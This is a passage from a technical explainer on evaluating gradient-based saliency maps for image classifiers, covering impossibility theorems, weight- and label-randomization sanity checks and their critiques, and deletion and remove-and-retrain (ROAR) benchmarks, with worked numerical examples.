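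Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, revise this account. In a task such as telling cats from dogs against varied backgrounds, a full model of the images must include the backgrounds, but the best possible classifier can ignore them. They prove that its gradients point only along the "signal", meaning the part of the image that carries information about the label. (The backgrounds must also be unrelated to the signal, which rules out suppressor variables.)

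For small amounts of noise, a network's gradients provably lie along the directions in which real images vary exactly when its output is robust to changes in other directions. In experiments, networks that were more robust in this way had gradients that looked more like those of an image-generating model. This explains why robust networks have tidy saliency maps, without requiring the assumption that these networks model whole images.

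A simple way to avoid the problem of logit freedom is to differentiate a quantity that the added function can't affect. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show that the gradient of a probability is such a quantity's gradient: it stays the same because the added function has the same slope for every class and so cancels in the chain-rule formula given earlier. In the example, the gradient of the probability is (0.28, −0.07, 0) with or without the added term. The gradient of the difference between the two logits is also unchanged, at (4, −1, 0).

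Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities to logits, but recommend logits for methods, such as the plain gradient, whose gradients vanish when the network is confident. Srinivas and Fleuret add that when the loss gradient is close to zero, small accidental effects of training can outweigh it. They also show that a tiny ripple in the loss is enough to change its gradient. Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to the loss changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10.

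Practical evidence doesn't clearly favour probabilities either. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient methods located the relevant region better when they started from logits than from probabilities. For Grad-CAM, *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that the probability map, before negative values are removed, is a weighted sum of differences between the target class's logit map and those of the other classes. Subtracting the other classes' maps can remove regions that belong to a rival class. The difference between two logits has the same advantage without the fading, so it seems the safest choice when there is an obvious rival class.

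### Moving the zero point

Converting a temperature from degrees Celsius to kelvins adds a constant, so 20 becomes 293.15. A network can produce the same outputs after such a shift if its first-layer biases are adjusted. If a unit in that layer computes w · x + b and every input is shifted by m, changing b to b − w · m keeps the unit's value the same. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) argues that a saliency map should then stay the same too.

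If we subtract 1 from both features in the worked network, the input (1, 0.5) becomes (0, −0.5), and the network becomes 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 2). The output is still 2.5 and the gradient is still (4, −1), but gradient times input changes from (4, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), so x₁ loses its entire score. Integrated Gradients with a reference of (0, 0) changes from (3.5, −1) to (0, 0.5).

Kindermans and colleagues demonstrated this with two versions of a network that classifies handwritten digits. One took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, and both were 98.3% accurate. The researchers also tried offsets that varied across the image, such as a checkerboard.

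| Method | Same offset for every pixel | Patterned offset |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map unchanged | Map unchanged |
| Guided backpropagation | Map unchanged | Map unchanged |
| Gradient times input | Map changes | Map changes |
| Integrated Gradients, reference of zeros | Map changes | Map changes |
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | Map unchanged | Map changes |

The black reference gives every pixel the lowest value in the dataset, so it shifts with the images when the same offset is added to every pixel, but not when the offset is a pattern. SmoothGrad behaves like whichever method it averages. Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat to work out an offset that would make gradient times input display the cat. They limited the offset to 0.3 to keep the digit visible, and the digit's heatmap then showed a cat.

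Users of Integrated Gradients can fairly object that the reference should move with the data. If (0, 0) becomes (−1, −1) in the example, the scores are again 3.5 and −1. Normalising the data before computing the map can have the same effect, though Kindermans and colleagues warn that this won't cover every transformation. The result is therefore mainly a warning against treating zero as a neutral value. Gradient times input can't be repaired by moving the reference because it doesn't have one.

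The plain gradient passes this test, but it depends on units, as the petal example showed. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input do not depend on units, because a change of unit that multiplies a feature's value, or its distance from the reference, by some factor also divides the gradient by that factor.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular methods can do no better than guessing at certain questions about a model. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The main theorem is narrower, because it covers only methods with two properties:

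- **Complete**: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the references.
- **Linear**: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

Integrated Gradients is both linear and complete. So is SHAP, a widely used method that averages the effect of adding a feature over different combinations of the other features. The plain gradient is linear but not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

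The questions are about how the output changes when one feature moves within a set distance of its current value. Bilodeau and colleagues consider two in detail. A rejected loan applicant might ask whether raising a feature such as income would, on average, give a higher output than lowering it. A hospital might ask whether the output responds at all to a feature such as a watermark on an X-ray.

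Suppose a user has to choose between two answers and sees only the scores. By the theorem, the user's rate of correct decisions when the first answer is true, plus the rate when the second is true, can't exceed 1 in the worst case, the same total as tossing a coin. The proof assumes that some of the references lie outside the range in question, and that the class of models can combine any behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size generally meet the second condition.

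A model with one feature shows how this happens. Let the input be 1 and the reference 0. The function f = x rises from 0 to 1. The function f = min(3x, 2 − x) rises from 0 to 1.5 at the midpoint and then falls to 1. A complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both cases, because the output at the input is 1 higher than the output at the reference. But raising x above 1 increases the first function and decreases the second. The plain gradient gives the correct direction of change in both cases, since it is 1 for the first function and −1 for the second.

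Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can reliably detect whether a model responds to small enough changes in a feature, and that complete and linear methods can fail even for these changes. How small the changes must be depends on the model. For f = ReLU(x − 1.1), the gradient at x = 1 is zero, but raising x to 1.5 raises the output by 0.4. The gradient can fail for larger changes like this one for the reasons given under saturation and jumps.

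The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined how common bad cases are in a simple family of functions, axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For a range of references, every complete and linear method gives the wrong sign at x = 1 for more than a quarter of these functions.

They also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, changing each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing. This result is worse for the plain gradient than the theorems are, because the gradient should measure exactly the effect of changing one pixel slightly. Part of the reason may be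 that a single pixel barely affects the output. When they tried much smaller changes, the computed output sometimes didn't change at all.

They recommend testing the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the output. For one feature, their formula gives a 92% chance that five random queries will detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in the feature, provided the output never changes faster than the feature. For ten features together, about 20,000 queries give a chance of over 90%, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct queries are therefore practical for testing a suspicious watermark, but not for testing every combination of pixels in a photograph.

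*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. Two equally accurate models may rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a ranking that is faithful to each model can't be the same for both. The theorem applies to the plain gradient, which depends on the model it is computed from. Retraining a classifier can therefore reverse the ranking even if its accuracy stays the same.

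## Tests that scramble the model or its labels

The arguments so far used functions short enough to write out, but an image network has millions of weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that works on a network of any size. The test is to compute a map, destroy what the network has learned, and compute the map again. If the two maps look the same, the first can't have explained what the network learned.

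The plain gradient of a linear classifier passes easily, because new weights give a new map. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, can't pass. It uses only the photograph, so changing the network doesn't change its output. Adebayo and colleagues compared edge-detector pictures with the maps from several attribution methods, and some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the pictures.

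### Resetting the weights

The first test has four steps:

1. Compute maps for a set of images with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the logits, with random numbers.
3. Compute the maps again for the same images and compare them with the originals.
4. Reset the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.

In a second version, Adebayo and colleagues reset one layer at a time and left the others as trained, to see which layers each map depended on. The two versions gave similar results.

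They used Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet, and reset it in 17 blocks. They also trained a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Four measures of similarity compared the maps:

- The rank correlation of the signed scores, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.
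- The rank correlation of the scores' magnitudes.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two maps by brightness, contrast and pattern.
- The correlation between the directions of the edges in the two maps, known as HOG similarity.

### Retraining on shuffled labels

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels at random, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. They then trained a new network of the same design until it predicted the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images. Because the labels no longer depended on the images, the network had to memorise the label of each image, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. They compared its maps with those of a normally trained network on the same test images.

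The paper gives the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanations stayed the same after this shuffle, they never explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis. The label-shuffling test covered only the digit and clothing images.

### The results by method

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially when the weights were random and when the model was trained on shuffled labels. SmoothGrad's maps also changed substantially with shuffled labels.

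Guided backpropagation maps barely changed however many layers Adebayo and colleagues reset. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. In one example, a network estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray, and its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map of the same network with completely random weights. Shuffling the labels did change the guided backpropagation maps of digits, but most of the digit still got positive scores, so the maps looked like reasonable explanations.

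This fits the earlier example, where the guided backpropagation maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical. The network separates its classes in the top layer, so a map that hardly depends on that layer can explain little about why one class scored higher than another.

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues reset several blocks of Inception to random weights, a bird's outline remained visible in the maps, and the rank correlation of the magnitudes with those in the original maps stayed high. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. On that measure, both methods did as well as the plain gradient.

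Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on how similarity is measured. By SSIM, its maps for Inception stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation, which failed the test.

### Why absolute values change the verdict

A map can keep its shape while its signs are scrambled. Suppose a row of four pixels starts with two dark ones, with values of 0.1 and 0.2, and ends with two bright ones, each with a value of 1.

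| | Trained network | Scrambled network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −2, 3, −4) | (2, 4, −1, −3) |
| Gradient times input | (0.1, −0.4, 3, −4) | (0.2, 0.8, −1, −3) |

The magnitudes of the two gradients have a rank correlation of 0, so scrambling completely changed the plain saliency map. For gradient times input, the magnitudes have a rank correlation of 1, because the bright pixels rank highest whatever the gradient is. If the products keep their signs, the correlation is only 0.2. In a similar check, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied each image by random numbers instead of a gradient, and found that the image's own structure dominated the products.

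An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that explanations of networks with random weights were similar to those of trained networks. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in a 2018 note with maps of digits that kept the sign of each score. Integrated Gradients passes the test when the comparison uses signed scores.

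The signed scores from Integrated Gradients depend heavily on the trained weights, so the method does not ignore the model. But people usually look at a picture of the scores, and Adebayo and colleagues found that the shape of the digit was still obvious even when positive and negative scores were shown in different colours. An analyst could easily mistake the map of a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate explanation.

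### Edges from an untrained filter

Adebayo and colleagues suspected that the layout of a convolutional network produces edges by itself, and they showed how this can happen with a single filter. For example, a row of six pixels might have brightness 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, and the filter might have the arbitrary weights (1, −3, 1). The filter multiplies each group of three neighbouring pixels by its weights and adds the results. A rectifier then removes any negative totals, and the output is the sum of the remaining totals.

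Only the group (1, 1, 5), which crosses the edge, has a positive total: 1 − 3 + 5 = 3. The other three groups give −1, −9 and −5, so their rectifiers are off. The gradient is therefore (0, 1, −3, 1, 0, 0), and the map is bright at the edge and dark elsewhere, although the filter is untrained. More generally, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby rectifiers are on, and that pattern is constant across a flat region and changes at an edge.

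The example uses the plain gradient, which passes the weight test, so a method that passes can still draw edges for an untrained network. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that SmoothGrad's map of a bird turns into a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise as the weights become random.

An edge map will usually trace the object's outline, so a viewer may take it as a sign that the network recognised the object. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this is confirmation bias.

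### When the correct map should not change

The test assumes that a good map of the trained network should differ from a map of the random one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that whether the maps should differ depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network may respond to it as well. Two similar maps could then both be correct. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem because they show one object in the centre.

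The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses for the test. The test therefore mixes the effect of training on the map with the effect of the task. Yona and Greenfeld propose running the test on several tasks, including some where a trained network should rely on a part of the image that a random network would not favor.

They built three such tasks. In one, half of the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to tell whole digits from cut ones. In another, some images had a rectangle or an empty circle added beside the digit. One network learned to classify the digit and another to classify the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. The last task placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first kind of object determined the label. A network fine-tuned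 on the pairs reached about 77% accuracy.

Guided backpropagation now passed the test. For the pair above, its map for the fine-tuned network highlighted only the espresso, while its maps for a random network and for one without the fine-tuning highlighted both photographs. The plain gradient gave the same result. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the original failure may be due to the tasks, and that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

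Their evidence is a set of example maps, without similarity scores. It refutes the idea that guided backpropagation ignores the model altogether, but the guided backpropagation map for an ordinary photograph of a bird may still look the same whether or not the network is trained.

The same objection seems to apply to the label test, although Yona and Greenfeld focus on the weights. The background of a digit image is always black, so a network that memorises shuffled labels can only use the ink to tell images apart. A faithful map of that network would also highlight the ink.

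### Noise scores well

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to how the weight test measures similarity and how it scrambles the network. They became suspicious of the test because guided backpropagation did badly on it but clearly beat the plain gradient at finding the regions whose removal changes the prediction.

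SSIM contains a term for the covariance of the two maps, which measures how far their scores rise and fall together. Two unrelated patterns of noise have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is also close to zero. Low similarity is a good score in this test, so a method that ignored the network and drew fresh random noise for every map would do almost perfectly. When Adebayo and colleagues compared real maps with random noise as a calibration, the average similarity was also within 0.005 of zero on all four measures.

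The gradients of deep rectifier networks can resemble noise. This resemblance may explain part of the plain gradient's good score, but the test can't show how much.

### Resetting from the top leaves much in place

The other problem is that the test can penalize a perfectly faithful map. In the hand-worked network from earlier, the output is 3A + B, so the top layer consists of the weights 3 and 1. At the input (0.5, 1), rectifier A is off, and the gradient is B's weight times (1, 2). Whatever random number replaces that weight, x₂ scores twice as high as x₁. A faithful map would therefore keep its ranking, and the test would count this against it.

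Binder and colleagues argue more generally that if the lower layers don't respond to some part of an image, such as a smooth lake, no choice of weights in the upper layers can make the network respond to it. A faithful map therefore leaves the lake dark both before and after the upper layers' weights are reset. They also prove that strong signals tend to stay dominant under random weights. For example, if a layer has equal numbers of strong and weak signals, and the strong ones are at least ten times as large, the chance that the weak ones contribute more to a positive total in the next layer is at most about 3%.

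Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues reset one late layer of a ResNet-34, most of the signal bypassed that layer, so the logits before and after were strongly correlated. The explanations also barely changed, which was correct because the network's behavior had barely changed.

These arguments apply only while the lower layers keep their trained weights. They can't explain the X-ray example, where every weight in the network was random and the guided backpropagation map still looked the same. Edges produced by the network's architecture are a better explanation there.

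Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the model's behaviour changes. They recommend using the test only to check whether scrambling changes a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Two repairs

Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two new versions of the weight test in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and described them at greater length in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). The smooth version resets the layers from the bottom up instead of from the top down, and the efficient version compares the trained network only with a completely random one.

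The order in which layers are reset matters a good deal. On ImageNet, resetting a single layer at either end reduced the network's accuracy to chance, but the maps changed more when Hedström and colleagues started at the bottom. Guided backpropagation maps, which had seemed almost insensitive to the weights in the usual top-down order, now changed noticeably.

The smooth version reduces noise by averaging the maps of 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing them, much as SmoothGrad does. The gradient-based methods lost the most from this, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, and guided backpropagation was almost unaffected. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on the other. The noise that averaging removes therefore accounts for only a small part of the differences between methods.

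The efficient version drops similarity measures altogether. It sorts a map's scores into 100 bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram,

ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. The result is the relative increase in ξ when the network becomes random. If 90% of the scores fall in one bin and 10% in another, ξ is 0.33. If scrambling spreads them evenly over the two bins, ξ rises to 0.69, an increase of 113%. The idea is that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered.

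By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method was best on every network and dataset, and all ten scored poorly in absolute terms. Some ranked slightly below random scores in a few settings.

The efficient version can miss changes in a map because a histogram doesn't record where the scores are. If scrambling moved all the bright pixels from a dog to the sky, the entropy would stay the same and the saliency method would score zero. The entropy of an already speckled map also has less room to rise, so this version may penalise the plain gradient for its noise, whereas the original rewarded it.

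Hedström and colleagues then rated each version of the test by whether its results stayed stable under small disturbances and reacted to large ones, with 1 as a perfect score. The original scored between 0.52 and 0.69 in 16 settings. At least one of the new versions scored higher in every setting, though often by less than the margin of error, and none scored above 0.74.

### What remains of the 2018 result

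The plain gradient depends on what the network has learned, and none of the critics disputes this. The warning against judging maps by eye has also held up, since a map's values can change completely while it still shows the same bird. The claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model was too strong, because its maps change with the task and with the lower layers. Hedström and colleagues found that every method they tried changes at least a little. The ranking of methods has the weakest support, because it depends on the images, the order in which the layers are scrambled and the measure of similarity.

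*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) shows how much the measure matters. It resets the last three layers of VGG16, an image network, and compares the maps before and after. Lower numbers mean a larger change.

| Method | HOG similarity | Rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain saliency map | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| Gradient times input | 0.313 | 0.082 | 0.621 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
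| Deconvnet | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |

The deconvnet, the forerunner of guided backpropagation, ranks the pixels almost exactly the same after the weights are scrambled, but by SSIM it seems to depend on the weights more than Integrated Gradients does. The plain saliency map comes first on two measures and third on the other. Its rank correlation may be higher because it contains only magnitudes and so has no signs to scramble. Zimmermann and Loho cite Binder and colleagues' criticisms and treat the test as one diagnostic among several.

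### How researchers use the test now

The weight test has become routine. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, lists it as a standard measure of fidelity to the model. The test is especially useful for new methods whose maps look like edges. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces one such method and compares its maps for 100 ImageNet photographs before and after a full reset of the model's weights. The selected regions overlapped by only 4%, so the method can't just be detecting edges.

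Some researchers have added controls. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies the test to a weather-forecasting network, using five sets of random weights. It also compares each map with the input, which helps to detect maps that mostly copy the data. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both did well. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the routes that a method takes back through the network, as well as the finished heatmaps. This comparison can distinguish a trained network from a scrambled one even when their heatmaps look alike.

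The result of a scrambling test can still depend on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a type of map whose top tenth of image patches overlapped by only 0.109 before and after scrambling, about what chance would give, while its cosine similarity was 0.963, which on its own would suggest a clear failure. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative scores, even if they highlight different places.

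Passing such a test can also prove very little. *LAYER* (2025), a study of ultrasound images and back pain, takes a drop in the average size of the saliency scores as confirmation that the scores depend on the learned weights. But random weights that are smaller than the trained ones could shrink every score without changing the ranking.

Sarpong and Commey call both tests necessary but not sufficient. Passing is necessary only if scrambling changes how the network responds to the image, as the skip connections showed. To see why passing is not sufficient, suppose a program computes the plain gradient and then flips the map from left to right. Flipping doesn't change the rank correlation between the maps from before and after scrambling, so the program passes whenever the gradient does, even though it gives almost every pixel another pixel's score.

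## Tests that remove the highlighted features

If a saliency map shows what a classifier relies on, deleting the map's brightest pixels should harm the prediction more than deleting others. A map flipped from left to right should do badly on this test, even though it can pass a randomization test.

The simplest test of this kind, called deletion, removes pixels from highest-ranked to lowest and records the class probability after each step. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 with one map, but to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 with another, the first map is better at finding pixels that matter. Researchers plot the probability against the number of pixels removed and summarise each curve by the area under it, where a smaller area is better. Another test, insertion, starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

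These curves are still a common measure of faithfulness. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a network to produce maps that score as well as possible on them. On average, its maps score better than those of other methods, as expected, since the network was trained to optimize those scores. The better scores show that the maps are more faithful only if the curves measure faithfulness, which Møller and colleagues explicitly assume.

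The size of the steps can also matter. According to *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), the evidence in a very large image can cover less than 0.01% of it. With equal steps, the first step removes all of the evidence, so the curve can't show whether the map ranked that evidence first.

### Damaged images

Deleting a pixel means replacing it, usually with black, grey or a blurred value. If a network was trained on whole photographs, its accuracy may fall because the altered images are unlike its training data, rather than because the deleted pixels held information it relied on.

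Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose because it was not trained on images with pixels removed. ResNet-50, a standard image network, had an accuracy of 76.68% on ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the information needed to name the object, so most of the original fall came from the unfamiliar damage rather than from lost information.

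### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues built this retraining into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network, and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

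The test used ImageNet, photographs of birds (Birdsnap) and photographs of dishes (Food 101), with five networks trained for each setting. For comparison, pixels were also removed at random or as ranked by an edge detector. Neither ranking depends on the network, so any useful map should identify important pixels better than either.

The table gives the new networks' accuracy, in per cent, with 90% of the pixels removed.

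| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Plain gradient, signed | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 9.2 | 15.7 |

The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking of pixels in this test. On Birdsnap, a new network trained on only the tenth of the pixels that the gradient ranked lowest classified birds much more accurately than one trained on a random tenth. Ordinary SmoothGrad did even worse on that dataset. Removing the 90% of pixels it ranked highest left accuracy at 65.0%, almost as high as with nothing removed.

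### The effect of the signs

The result for the plain gradient is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it seems, because Hooker and colleagues ranked the gradients by signed value. Suppose four pixels have gradients of 2, 1, −3 and −4. Removing the top half by signed value removes the pixels with gradients of 2 and 1, which affect the output least. Ranking by magnitude, as a saliency map does, would remove the other two.

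Hooker and colleagues also tested squared gradients, which rank features in the same order as gradient magnitudes. In ROAR, the squared gradients did only slightly better than random, so the same applies to the usual saliency map. This is a poor result for a method meant to find the features that matter.

The reverse test kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the rest. On Birdsnap, keeping the top tenth by signed gradient gave an accuracy of 57.5%, against 37.2% for a random tenth. The bottom tenth was about as informative as the top tenth, and both were far more informative than random pixels. This fits the idea that large gradients of either sign tend to mark informative pixels.

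VarGrad did much worse on the reverse test. On ImageNet, keeping the tenth of pixels it ranked highest gave 53.4% accuracy, compared with 63.6% for random pixels and 67.6% for the signed gradient. Hooker and colleagues put little weight on the reverse test because most methods scored within a narrow range on it. But a method that finds the most informative pixels should do well on both tests.

### The two methods that did well

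SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both start like SmoothGrad, by adding noise to the image several times and computing a gradient for each copy. Hooker and colleagues used 15 copies. If gⱼ is a pixel's gradient in copy j, n is the number of copies and ḡ is the average of the gⱼ, the scores are

SmoothGrad-Squared = (1/n) Σⱼ gⱼ²,

VarGrad = (1/n) Σⱼ (gⱼ − ḡ)².

The first is the average squared gradient and the second is the variance of the gradient. They differ only by ḡ², the square of the average gradient, so they are nearly equal when the positive and negative gradients cancel.

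Suppose one pixel has gradients of 3, −3, 3 and −3 in four noisy copies of an image, and another has a gradient of 1 in all four. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which Hooker and colleagues computed by averaging the signed gradients, gives the first pixel 0 and the second 1. SmoothGrad-Squared gives them 9 and 1, and VarGrad gives them 9 and 0. The last two methods rank the first pixel higher because the output responds strongly to it, even though the direction of the response changes between copies.

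Squaring alone brought only a small gain, so most of the improvement needs both squaring and averaging. Hooker and colleagues left the explanation to future work, but they noticed that the two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

### A new network is not the old one

Retraining deals with the damaged images but changes what the test measures. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) points out that the retrained network is a surrogate that learned from different images, so findings about it may not hold for the original. The same doubt applies to the Parzen-window method, which also explains a surrogate.

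The problem is clearest when features duplicate each other. The earlier classifier uses only x₁, so a perfectly faithful map highlights x₁ alone. If x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, a new classifier trained without x₁ learns to use x₂ and loses no accuracy, which makes the perfect map look worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is gone, so they test several levels of removal. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often near-copies, so when a map highlights scattered pixels, removing them leaves many of the copies in place.

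Hooker and colleagues ran an experiment to justify retraining that also shows how much the original and retrained models can differ. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. When they removed features in this order without retraining, a linear model's accuracy soon fell, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they began removing the informative features. They conclude that only retraining exposes the bad ranking.

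The formula for their data allows another interpretation. All 16 features contain the same noise in different amounts, and a linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to subtract it from the other four. These 12 are suppressor variables, like age in the blood-pressure example. The original model relied on them and lost accuracy when they were removed, but the retrained model could compare the four informative features with one another instead. Retraining therefore correctly showed which features were informative, but the ranking was less wrong about the original model than it seemed.

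### Comparing the top with the bottom

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, changed the comparison. If pixels with larger gradients matter more, a network trained on only the top-ranked pixels should beat one trained on only the bottom-ranked ones. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the difference:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with only the top k% kept − accuracy with only the bottom k% kept.

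If the top 10% of pixels give an accuracy of 60% and the bottom 10% give 70%, the score is −10 percentage points. A random ranking scores zero on average. Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the magnitude of the gradient, so the gradient's signs can't explain their results. They compared normally trained networks with adversarially trained (robust) ones.

| Dataset | Type of network | Ordinary training | Robust |
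|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Fully connected | Top pixels predict better | Top pixels predict much better |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Fully connected | Mostly no better than random | Top pixels predict better |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Top pixels predict worse when under 40% are kept | Top pixels generally predict better |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Top pixels predict worse when under 40% are kept | Top pixels generally predict better |

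ImageNet-10 groups ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes. The gradients of the two ordinary ResNets ranked pixels backwards, since a new network learned more about the label from pixels with small gradients than from pixels with large ones. This is stronger evidence against the plain gradient than a near-random score would be. But the result for house numbers shows that ordinary training does not always produce a bad map.

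Robust networks did well on all four datasets, and stronger adversarial training widened the gap between their highest- and lowest-ranked pixels. On the house-number dataset, with 10% of the pixels kept, they scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the ordinary network. These results give some support to their tidy maps beyond how they look. They don't help someone explain an ordinary network, because the better map describes a different network.

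### Information in the shape of the hole

The position of the removed pixels can reveal the label. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) imagine a task in which the classifier has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so the test blacks it out. The retrained network can then just check which side is black, so its accuracy stays high and the map scores poorly even though it highlighted the right pixels.

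Rong and colleagues express this using mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the label, M the mask of removed pixels, and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left-hand side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information in the shape of the mask. The third term offsets the second, but it is zero if the altered image reveals the mask, as when every removed pixel has a special colour.

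Their remedy, called ROAD, fills the holes so that they are hard to detect. With the holes filled this way, retraining made little difference to the results, so they skip it and cut computation by up to 99%. They also found that removing the highest-ranked pixels first and removing the lowest-ranked first gave more consistent rankings of the methods.

### Blurry maps score better

The shape of the removed region can also make a useless map look good. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) compared two ways of removing pixels from photographs of birds (CUB-200). Neither method uses the network. One removes pixels scattered at random, and the other removes a single randomly placed rectangle. The table gives the retrained network's accuracy.

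| Share of the image removed | Scattered pixels | One block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Removing scattered pixels from a picture of a bird leaves a sparse version of the whole bird, which a new network can still recognise. Removing a random block that covers nine-tenths of the image leaves little more than a margin. The random block is therefore an excellent explanation by ROAR's standard, although it contains no information about the network.

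This matters for VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, since Hooker and colleagues saw them remove whole objects. VarGrad reduced accuracy to 9.2% on Birdsnap, compared with 5.3% for the random block on CUB-200. The two experiments used different bird photographs and different training, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the random block's result shows that a method can produce a very low accuracy without using any information about the network.

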